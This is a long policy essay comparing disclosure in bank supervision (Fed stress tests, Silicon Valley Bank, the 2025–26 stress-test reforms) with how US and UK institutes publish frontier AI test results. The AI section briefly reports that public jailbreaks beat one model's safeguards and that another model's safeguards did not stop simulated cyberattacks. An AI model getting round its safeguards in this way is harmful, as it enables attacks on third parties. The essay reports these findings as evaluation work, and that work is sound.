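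Some evidence of this comes from Argentina. In 1998 its public credit registry announced that it would start including 540,000 small borrowers. Some lenders already knew bad things about their own customers and learned nothing new about them from the announcement. These lenders still cut their lending, presumably because they expected other lenders to do the same after seeing the information.

More reassuringly, Flannery and colleagues found no sign that the stress tests had reduced traders' own research on the banks.

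Goldstein and Sapra conclude that publication is useful overall, particularly for the stability of the banking system. They suggest that totals for all banks would often be enough, since these avoid most of the four problems. If supervisors name individual banks, they should check the figures carefully, publish details of each bank's risks and, when the news is bad, announce a credible remedy. American officials did most of this in 2009. Totals alone would probably not have worked then, because investors needed to know which banks were short of capital and by how much.

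### When partial disclosure protects more banks

Goldstein and Leitner examine the insurance problem in more detail. In their model, a bank suffers an extra loss if its assets turn out to be worth less than 1, for example because it faces a run or can't make a profitable investment. A regulator can estimate each bank's value, but nobody can predict the good or bad luck that comes later. Banks can protect themselves by pooling their risks, so that each receives the average value of the pool. Pooling protects them only if that average is at least 1.

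In an illustrative group of 12 banks, six are strong, with an expected value of 1.1, and six are weak, with an expected value of 0.7. We assume for now that the banks don't know which kind they are.

If the regulator reveals nothing, investors treat all 12 banks alike. Their average value is 0.9, which is too low for a pool to form, so even the strong banks have no protection against bad luck. If the regulator reveals everything, the six strong banks, worth 1.1 each, form a pool that excludes the weak ones.

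The regulator can do better by announcing one group of all six strong banks and two of the weak ones, without saying which is which. Their average value is (6 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.7) / 8 = 1, which is just enough. Adding a third weak bank would bring the average below 1, and the group would no longer work for any bank in it.

| What the regulator reveals | Strong banks protected | Weak banks protected | Total |
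|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The value of every bank | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One mixed group of eight | 6 | 2 | 8 |

In better times, secrecy would be best. If the weak banks were worth 0.95 each, the average of all 12 would be 1.025, and every bank could join the pool as long as the regulator disclosed nothing. Full disclosure would raise the average in the strong banks' pool to 1.1, but those banks would be protected anyway, and the six weak banks would lose their protection. This loss of insurance through early information is called the Hirshleifer effect, after the economist who described it in 1971.

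The result changes if banks know their own strength. A strong bank gives up 0.1 by joining a pool worth 1, so it will join only if the protection is worth at least that much. Suppose falling below 1 causes an extra loss of 0.5, and a strong bank has a 20% chance of suffering it. The protection is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the bank is just willing to join. If the chance is only 10%, the protection is worth 0.05, and the bank will insist on a pool worth at least 1.05. The regulator can then include only one weak bank for every seven strong ones, instead of one for every three. In general, Goldstein and Leitner find that more disclosure is needed when banks know their own condition, and that full disclosure is best in some circumstances.

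Real supervisors would find this policy hard to follow. They would have to give some weak banks the same good mark as strong ones and refuse to name the weak banks, even if a journalist, a court or Congress asked. Investors would know the rule in advance, so they would pay a fair price on average, but a supervisor would still struggle to defend a good mark given to a bank that later failed.

In the model's example, full disclosure hurts weak banks because nobody will share risks with them. This may also explain why the 2009 test could name weak banks safely. The Treasury had promised to supply capital in that situation, so the ten banks with shortfalls did not have to conceal their weakness. Publishing bad findings without such a remedy is riskier. The model implies that in normal times, when the average bank is sound, regulators should disclose much less than the Federal Reserve does now.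 But the US stress tests have run for years without obvious signs of the predicted harm.

### What examiners still keep secret

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required annual publication of the stress test results, but not of the results of ordinary bank examinations. Examiners work at the largest banks all year. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and exposure to changes in interest rates and other market prices, and send it letters listing problems it must fix.

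These ratings and letters are confidential supervisory information. Under the Federal Reserve's rules they belong to the regulator, and a bank may not publish them without permission, even if the rating is good. A drug company, by contrast, has always been free to release its own rejection letter. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act protects bank examination records from public requests.

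Banks may not advertise good ratings because, if they could, depositors would soon suspect every bank that stayed silent. The FAA's worry about candor applies here too, since bankers will be more guarded if they expect their admissions to be published. As in aviation, this worry matters less for data that companies must submit by law.

Regulators generally publish formal enforcement orders against banks. A listed bank must also tell investors about important risks to its business, but it can't tell them that an examiner has raised the same risks. Investors therefore have to judge a bank from its accounts and, if it is large enough, its stress test results.

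Goldstein and Leitner note that during the financial crisis the Federal Reserve published the results of its 2009 stress tests but not the names of banks that used its special emergency lending facilities. Borrowing from a central bank can look like a sign of distress, so a bank that fears being named may wait too long to ask. Congress later required the Federal Reserve to publish the names of banks that use its regular lending program, the discount window, but only after about two years. Outsiders can then check the Federal Reserve's decisions, and the delay spares borrowers most of the danger of a run.

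### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023. Its customers had withdrawn $42 billion the day before and were trying to take out $100 billion more. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with examination letters and ratings that it normally keeps secret.

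The public could now read what examiners had told the bank. In November 2021 they had criticized its planning for a sudden loss of deposits. In May 2022 they found its board and risk management inadequate, and that November they criticized how it measured interest rate risk. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had rated its liquidity as satisfactory even after finding the planning problems. Barr concluded that supervisors had not understood how serious the bank's problems were, and had not acted forcefully enough on those they did identify.

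The Federal Reserve deserves credit for releasing the records, which were as embarrassing to it as to the bank. It could choose which documents to release and when, but it could not have avoided scrutiny altogether, because the law requires its inspector general to review a costly bank failure. As with the 787 battery, outsiders could read the records only after the failure.

It is unclear whether earlier publication would have saved the bank. If depositors had read the first letter in November 2021, management would have been under pressure to fix the problems while it still had more than a year. But more than 90% of deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble, and publishing the letter might have caused the run sooner. Secrecy did not prevent the run either. The bank's published accounts already showed that its bonds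 had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as its total equity.

Publishing findings after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does with discount window loans, might be a reasonable compromise. A two-year delay would have been too long to help this bank's depositors, but researchers and Congress could have seen that examiners were finding many problems but forcing banks to fix few of them. Supervisors might also have followed up on their letters more firmly if they had expected them to become public.

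The stress test would not have given much warning of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank had grown so quickly that it was not due to take part until 2024. Its bonds lost value because interest rates rose, but the Federal Reserve assumed in its main scenario for 2023 that rates would fall. The Fed made the same assumption in 2026, so a bank with the same weakness could still get a reassuring result.

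## Bank stress tests: publishing the test itself

Until October 2025, nobody outside the Federal Reserve could repeat its stress test calculations. The Fed published how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession but kept its equations secret. It has since released them, and in September 2026 it adopted rules that let the public comment on the test every year. If a regulator publishes its method, outsiders can find mistakes in it, but banks can also work out how to get a better result without becoming safer.

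### What the Fed published and what it withheld

The test combines 21 models. Some estimate losses on loans, others estimate trading losses or revenue, and the rest turn these figures into capital ratios. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposal that led to the new rules, explains that for most types of loan the expected loss in each quarter is

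probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default.

Suppose customers owe a bank $10 billion, the chance of default in a quarter is 2%, and the bank loses 40% of what defaulting customers owe. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × $10 billion, or $80 million. Banks knew this formula, but they didn't know how the Fed arrived at a figure like the 2%. The Fed uses an equation that links defaults to the state of the economy and the features of each loan, with coefficients that determine how much each factor counts.

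The Fed disclosed more about its stress tests in stages. In 2013 it published a policy on how it designs scenarios. Until 2018 it described the models in an appendix to each year's results, and in 2019 it began to publish more about their structure, including each model's main variables. A bank could learn from this which variables affected its projected losses, but not by how much.

The Fed gave banks the scenario by February 15 each year. They could not adjust their loans to it, because the Fed tested their balance sheets from the previous December 31.

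### Why the equations were secret

The simplest reason for secrecy is that a bank could exploit any mistake in the models. For example, a bank might expect two types of loan to lose 6% each in a severe recession, while the Fed's model predicts 6% for the first and 4% for the second. Moving $10 billion from the first type to the second would cut the bank's projected loss by $200 million without making it any safer. If the second type would really lose 8%, the move would make the bank riskier even though its test result improved.

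A bank can also reduce a risky position shortly before the date on which the Fed records its holdings, then build it up again. Supervisors call this window dressing. A bank that knew the equations would know which positions to reduce.

The Fed also worried about what it calls a "model monoculture". Banks run their own stress tests, which are most useful when they pick up risks that the Fed has missed. If banks copied the Fed's models, they would all miss the same risks as the Fed and might all buy the assets that it treats too leniently. A bad bet that may do little damage to the financial system when one bank makes it could cause a crisis if every large bank made it.

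Secrecy did not remove these risks. In discussing window dressing, the Federal Reserve's proposal cites work from 2019 and 2020 on how banks behave around stress tests. Banks did not have the equations in those years, but they could learn a lot from the scenarios, the published loss rates and their own past results.

### The banks' complaint

The case for secrecy weakened in 2020, when the Fed began using the results to set each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold above the minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's CET1 ratio from the start of the test to its lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. First Citizens' ratio fell by 4.5 percentage points in the 2026 test, so in a normal year its buffer would have been 4.5% plus the dividends. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point of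 buffer is $5 billion of capital.

Banks objected that the Fed's secret models were setting binding requirements without the public comment that federal rules normally go through. FlyersRights lost a similar argument about secret law in the 737 MAX case because Boeing's test methods weren't binding. The banks had a stronger claim because the Fed's models determined how much capital they had to hold.

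They also complained that results changed too much from year to year. A bank could plan its lending around one requirement and then face a different one a year later, without knowing how much its own decisions had caused the change. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), she also criticized the lack of "any meaningful appeals process". Banks had 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider a buffer, though it is hard to show that a calculation is wrong without seeing it. Goldman Sachs had still won an appeal by October 2024.

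On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek comment on its models and scenarios. Industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs still sued it that month, asking for more openness and a say in how it made the rules, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report published on a Chinese financial news site. Bowman later said the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

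The banks had a good argument about procedure, but they also wanted lower requirements. The two complaints can be addressed separately. The Fed could make requirements steadier by averaging two years of results, as it proposed in April 2025, without revealing any equations.

### The 2025 proposal

The Fed released its main proposal on October 24, 2025, and it appeared in the Federal Register on November 18. At the same time the Fed put full documentation of the models on its website, including the equations, variables and coefficients. It also explained the models' limitations and the alternatives it had considered. The public had until January 22, 2026, to comment.

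| | Earlier practice | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Models | General descriptions and main variables | Full documentation by May 15 each year |
| Changes to models | The Fed decided without formal public comment | Public comment first, if the change is material |
| Scenarios | Final version by February 15 | Draft by October 15, at least 30 days for comment, final version by February 15 |
| Balance sheets tested | December 31 | September 30 |

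The change in the last row is meant to prevent gaming. If the Fed published a draft scenario in October and tested the balance sheets of December 31, banks would have more than two months to adjust them. The proposal would instead use balance sheets dated before the draft's release, but these would be three months older when the results appeared.

The Fed also proposed extending the period from which it can pick any day to test large banks' trading positions, from five months to a full year. A bank that wanted to hide a risky position would have to keep it small for much longer.

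A change to a model would count as material if the Fed estimated that it would move any bank's projected CET1 ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or move the ratios of all tested banks by an average of at least 0.1 points in either direction. The Fed would judge each change separately, so it could make three changes that each cut one bank's ratio by 0.15 points, or 0.45 points in total, without asking for comment, as long as the average effect of each stayed below 0.1 points. The public would at least see the changes in the May documentation, before the results came out.

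The rule on material changes would also make it harder for the Fed to respond to surprises. During the pandemic, hotels had so many empty rooms that the model for commercial property loans gave unreasonable results, and the Fed adjusted it during the test. Under the proposal, the Fed would have to seek comment before making any material adjustment.

The Fed does not release the results of its internal checks on the models, though it asked the public whether it should. Outsiders can therefore read a model's equations without knowing what the Fed's own reviewers thought of them.

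### What the Fed expected to gain and lose

The Fed hoped that academics and analysts would find errors and suggest better methods. Banks could plan more accurately and might lend more if they were surer of their future requirements. Investors could judge a bank's risks better if they understood how the Fed had calculated that bank's losses.

The Federal Reserve acknowledged that publishing the test could help banks arrange their holdings to minimize capital requirements, and that risks could build up where its models were weak. It also warned that seeking public comment would take staff time, so officials might prefer simple, familiar models to ones for exploring new dangers. The test could then give an "increasingly stale view" of how banks would cope in a crisis.

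The Fed still concluded that the benefits justified the costs, but it did not estimate how far gaming would reduce capital. This is a serious omission because gaming was the main reason for keeping the models secret. A precise estimate would have been difficult, but the Fed could have identified loans for which its predicted losses were well below the banks' own estimates and calculated how much capital a bank would save by buying more of them.

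Bank examiners can also guard against gaming. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes a supervisor who said that officials would watch for changes in banks' portfolios and make sure that banks held enough capital for their risks. Examiners can see far more of a bank's business than the public can. But their findings are secret, so a published test that depends on them to prevent gaming is less open than it looks. The public couldn't tell, for example, that examiners were doing too little about the problems at Silicon Valley Bank.

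### Barr's dissent

Michael Barr, the Fed governor who led the review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, cast the only vote against the proposal. He gave ten reasons in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025).

He expected that if the test were published, banks would game the models, neglect their own risk management, and reduce the voluntary capital they hold above their requirements. Banks hold this cushion partly because they can't be sure what the next test will require. The uncertainty they complain about may therefore make them safer, though it also makes lending more expensive.

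Barr also predicted a "one-way ratchet", in which banks would object when a model overstated their losses but not when it understated them. The Fed would then mostly hear reasons to lower requirements. This seems likely, because banks have more money at stake and more specialists than anyone else who might comment. Academics and advocacy groups can now use the same equations to argue that a model understates losses, but few of them have the staff to check 21 models every year.

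Barr's largest figure concerns the new models that the Fed proposed along with the disclosure rules. Using the new models for loan losses, trading losses and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud or system failures) in the 2024 or 2025 test would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gave banks a reason to make those estimates optimistic.

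The $115 billion is a reason to object to those particular models, not to publishing models, since the Fed could publish strict ones too. Barr could make this criticism in public, with numbers, partly because the Fed had released its proposed changes for comment.

Barr's complaint about timing is harder to answer. The Fed published the equations on the same day it asked for comments on whether to publish them. If commenters had persuaded it that secrecy was better, it couldn't have made the equations secret again, at least until it had changed the models substantially. The Fed could have asked first, or released one or two models as a trial.

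According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, Barr instead wanted to raise minimum capital levels and stop using the stress test to set binding requirements. The Fed could then change the test freely, and banks would have a much weaker claim to comment on it. But supervisors would have to use their own judgment to deal with risks at particular banks, which banks might find even less predictable than a secret model.

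### The freeze and the final rule

On February 4, 2026, the Fed adopted the scenario for that year's test, which was much like the draft it had published in October. It also voted to leave banks' stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027. Bowman said the delay would let the Fed correct its models in response to public comments before using them to calculate new buffers (Federal Reserve, 2026). For the 2026 test, the Fed would mostly use the previous year's models, with limited adjustments.

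Barr dissented from both decisions. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), he argued that the freeze was an example of the stagnation he had predicted, because banks would keep "outdated" buffers instead of ones based on their current risks. He also thought the model adjustments had made the test too easy.

The freeze shows that public comment can delay new requirements, but the Fed chose to impose it. The Fed could have set buffers from the 2026 results while it considered the comments, as its rules would normally have required. The delay also came while the Fed was introducing a new system, so it is weak evidence of how that system will work in later years.

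That June, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by less than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). We would expect this if Barr was right about the adjustments, though higher interest income also played a part.

The final rules followed on September 30, 2026. The board approved them six to one, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. 鲍 reports that they are largely the same as the 2025 proposals and that Barr again cast the dissenting vote. The public will be able to comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.

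From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results when it sets the buffer. Suppose a bank's ratio falls three points in one test and five in the next. Leaving dividends aside, its buffer would have risen from 3% to 5% under the old method, but with averaging it will be 4%. The Fed expects its changes to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level of capital. But averaging also means that a bank that really has become riskier will at first face only half of the increase.

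One change goes against Barr's prediction that comments would only weaken the test. In its 2025 proposal, the Fed asked whether it should test trading banks against more than one sudden market shock. Under the final rules, it will use two shocks each year and count the larger loss. Other things being equal, that makes the test stricter, and a bank will find it harder to arrange its trades to suit two shocks than one. Before the vote, Bowman said that two new provisions came from public comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

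The bank groups welcomed the rules. The critics included Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets. He thought the stress tests were becoming increasingly hollow, and that the Fed should stop using them to set capital requirements and use them to find weaknesses that banks would then have to fix. His proposal is close to Barr's alternative.

The Fed also asked for comments on a better model of banks' income from sources other than interest, such as fees. So far, then, its new process hasn't stopped it from revising its models. A harder test of the process will come when the Fed wants a change that would raise requirements and the banks object.

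### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

American regulators had published a stress model in full once before. Their test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed a large share of American mortgages. Both passed the test before they failed in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined the case in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). In its 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve cites their study and gives the model as an example of one that had become stale and lost much of its usefulness.

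The case shows that a company can pass a fully published test and still collapse. It also supports the worry that published models go stale. A model that was reasonable when officials wrote it can become misleading as the market changes, and officials have a reason to leave it alone if changing it requires a long public process.

But the case is weak evidence that publication itself did the damage. A secret model would have become just as stale if nobody had updated it. That both companies passed does not show that they gamed the test. To show that, we would need evidence that they bought mortgages the model treated too leniently, and to rule out other reasons for buying them. The case also involves only two companies, both dependent on American mortgages, whereas the Fed tests banks with many kinds of business.

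Under the Fed's 2025 proposal, recalculating a model's coefficients with new data doesn't count as changing the model, so officials can do it every year without asking for public comments. This should help keep the models up to date as conditions change gradually. It will help less when banks start selling a new kind of loan or an old equation leaves out something important, because the Fed will then have to change the equation and may need to ask for comments first.

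### Predictable results from secret models

Glasserman and Tangirala's *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015) reports a near-perfect correlation between banks' projected losses in 2013 and 2014, one sign that the tests had become predictable. The Fed still kept its equations secret in those years, so secrecy was not enough to stop banks from anticipating the results.

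This high correlation is consistent with the banks' complaint about swings. It means that the banks with the largest projected losses in one year also had the largest the next year. If every bank's losses rose by a quarter, the correlation would be perfect, but every bank might need more capital. A bank could therefore have a good idea of how it would compare with its rivals and still be unsure of its own requirement.

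Predictable results don't prove that banks were gaming the test. A bank's loans change slowly, so if the Fed imagines a similar recession each year, the losses should be similar too. We also can't learn from the study how banks will behave now that they have the equations, because it predates their release by ten years.

This predictability somewhat weakens the case for secrecy, because banks could already anticipate part of what the Fed was hiding. But it supports Barr's concern about the test becoming routine. If the test was becoming predictable when the Fed could change its models without consulting anyone, annual comments and tighter scenario guidelines will probably make it more predictable. The Fed can publish its equations and still surprise banks with the scenario, as long as it uses balance sheets from a date before it reveals the scenario and is willing to test a different kind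 of crisis. Interest rates fell in its main scenarios for 2023 and 2026, which posed little threat to a bank vulnerable to rising rates, as Silicon Valley Bank was, whether or not it could see the equations.

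## What governments publish about frontier AI tests

The law requires the Federal Reserve to publish its stress test results every year. The American and British bodies that test frontier AI models have no such duty, so officials decide case by case what to release. They have published detailed findings on some models and nothing on others. In 2026 the US government became more secretive about American models while continuing to report on Chinese ones.

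### The joint reports of 2024

In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, as they were then called, published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later they published another on OpenAI's o1. Both companies had given the institutes access before release. The institutes tested each model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and compared it with other models from both companies to show how much had changed.

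In one American test, o1 solved 45% of 40 publicly available hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. For the Sonnet report, the American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and most of them worked.

The institutes wrote the reports themselves, named the models and described their methods. But they published about four weeks after Anthropic released Sonnet and two weeks after OpenAI released o1, so customers could not read the findings until after release, though the developers could act on them before. Even the FDA's two-day rule for committee documents lets outsiders read them before the decision.

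The institutes also did not say whether either model was safe enough to release. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Giving no verdict was reasonable, since they had no power to stop a release and no agreed standard for passing or failing a model. But readers had to judge for themselves whether 45% was alarming, and they could not tell how much say the developers had over the text.

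### Reports on Chinese models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained models for anyone to download. CAISI, the American institute's name since 2025, can therefore test these models without asking the developer and publish bad results without risking its access. The 1969 hearing aid ruling also fits these tests closely, because the government runs them with its own staff and the company supplies no confidential data.

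Several Chinese companies release their best models this way. CAISI evaluated models from DeepSeek in 2025. That November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and described it as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones.

In a longer report, CAISI (2026) explains how it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five fields. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with models released two months earlier.

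The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer can train a model on public questions, even by accident, but not on questions the developer has never seen. To guard against bias, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

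To combine the benchmarks into one score, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales the abilities so that each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

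CAISI publishes the formula and keeps some of the questions secret, so outsiders can follow its reasoning but can't repeat all of its measurements. For years the Federal Reserve did the reverse with its stress tests, publishing each scenario but not the equations. Both were trying to stop the companies they tested from preparing for the exact test.

Readers also have a reason to look for national bias. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. The V4 report itself seems fair. CAISI acknowledged, for instance, that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

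The greater problem is which models CAISI chooses to report on. The individual model evaluations that NIST lists from 2025 and 2026 are of Chinese models. The American public can read a government assessment of DeepSeek V4 but no similar one of GPT-5.5, although CAISI plainly has its test scores.

### American models: agreements and system cards

Testers depend much more on the developer when they test the leading American models, most of which are closed. Anyone can pay to use such a model, but the public version has safeguards that make it refuse some requests. To measure the most harmful things a model can do, testers need a version with those safeguards turned off.

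OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The new agreements covered testing before public release for weaknesses that could lead to cyberattacks, military misuse or other national security problems. The Commerce Department put details of these agreements on its website, then took the page down. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's home page.

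Little is known about the publication terms in the AI agreements, such as whether a developer can veto a report or propose redactions. These terms could decide a later lawsuit over disclosure. In the 737 MAX case, the trial judge counted a 1982 agreement between the FAA and Boeing as evidence that Boeing could expect confidentiality. A similar promise of confidentiality in the AI agreements would make it much harder for a requester to get a developer's data, though probably not the scores from CAISI's own tests.

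Without a government report, the public usually learns about these tests from the developer's system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that the American and British institutes had tested the model before release for catastrophic risks, including those from weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic said the institutes' work had informed its decision to release the model, but did not give their results.

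A system card comes out on the day of release, earlier than the joint reports of 2024 did. But the developer chooses the words and decides what to leave out, much as drug companies did when they announced that the FDA had rejected their drugs. Lurie's team had the FDA's letters, so it could show that those announcements left out most of the agency's points. Nobody outside the governments and companies can make the same comparison for AI, so we don't know whether system cards are more complete than the drug companies' announcements were.

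### The reported halt in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. A week later the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman replied only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

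Some officials thought the order gave other agencies work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry within the government may also have played a part.

Nobody has published the instruction, so its exact scope is unclear. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes it as covering the capabilities of leading AI models. However, CAISI kept reporting on Chinese models. In July it posted its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, was about as good at cyberattacks as an American model released four months earlier.

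Later that month CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI, on two tasks. The first was to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The second was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

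The testers also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting either kind of attack. They published on July 23, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for making it available to download. Companies could therefore read the findings before installing it. The testers acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company.

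NIST's list also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and a draft guide on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, open for comment until February 2027. Taken literally, then, the Associated Press went too far in November when it wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research", in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

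CAISI's reports have nevertheless become less informative in some ways. In May it published scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 alongside DeepSeek's. In the Kimi K3 report, the two institutes gave average results for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. The GLM-5.2 assessment still names American models, but as reference points for a Chinese model.

The center also seems to have dropped a subject the White House asked it to cover. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directed CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and official propaganda, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI's latest evaluations reportedly left this out. Fear of helping attackers can't explain the omission, because findings about censorship wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

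### Two models withdrawn without a published finding

A regulator's most important finding is usually a refusal. CAISI can't refuse a model, but in June 2026 another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, came close to doing so. According to the complaint in a later lawsuit, Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the bureau sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12 and gave it ninety minutes to comply, and Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide.

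Access to Mythos 5 returned first, but only for "trusted partners" designated by government agencies. On June 30 the bureau lifted all its export controls on the two models. According to Protect Democracy, officials have not published the partners' names or explained how they chose them.

The only official reason given in the complaint is the bureau's legal authority, an export-control power it had never used to restrict access to an AI model. The complaint cites no published test result and doesn't describe the danger or explain what had changed by June 30. The timing suggests a link with the concern about Mythos that the *Journal* had reported three days earlier, but this is an inference. The government might have found a specific flaw that Anthropic then fixed, or officials might have reconsidered a hasty decision.

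Other regulators have acted just as quickly and still published their reasons. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 within a day of the second battery failure and later printed the emergency order in the Federal Register. Officials may have good reasons not to describe a dangerous ability while anyone can still use it. That argument was strongest in the first hours and weakened once Anthropic suspended access. By July the government could probably have published at least a short account of why it intervened and why it stopped.

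### A framework that only some companies have seen

The June order also set up a new review of models before release. It told agencies to create a classified process for deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also asked for a voluntary framework, due within 60 days, under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A developer might therefore not see all the findings on its own model.

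On August 3 the White House announced that its AI framework was ready. An official acknowledged that it was not classified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. On August 4 officials went through the framework with these three companies and others, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported that the details would go only to selected companies that might choose to take part.

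The public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers, how capable a model must be to qualify, or which trusted partners get early access. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know either, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it.

By contrast, the Federal Reserve hid its stress test equations from everyone, including the banks, to prevent gaming. That reasoning may justify keeping the AI benchmarks classified, but not keeping the framework from the public, since the companies most able to exploit it have already read it.

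Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that open-weight models were exempt from the framework in August, though officials were considering including them. As long as the exemption lasts, the government reviews closed American models under unpublished rules, while CAISI publishes reports on open-weight Chinese models.

### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

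On August 7, Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, asked four agencies for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act. Its letters are collected in *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). The group sued on September 1, arguing that new models appear so often that the information would be out of date within weeks.

Protect Democracy supports testing. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for the group that frontier models should be "rigorously tested for safety and security". The group did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. On September 15, after talks with the government, it narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the trusted partners, the program's legal authority, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a related scheme through which companies and the government share information about software flaws.

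The Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four agencies on October 30. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes both:

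| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

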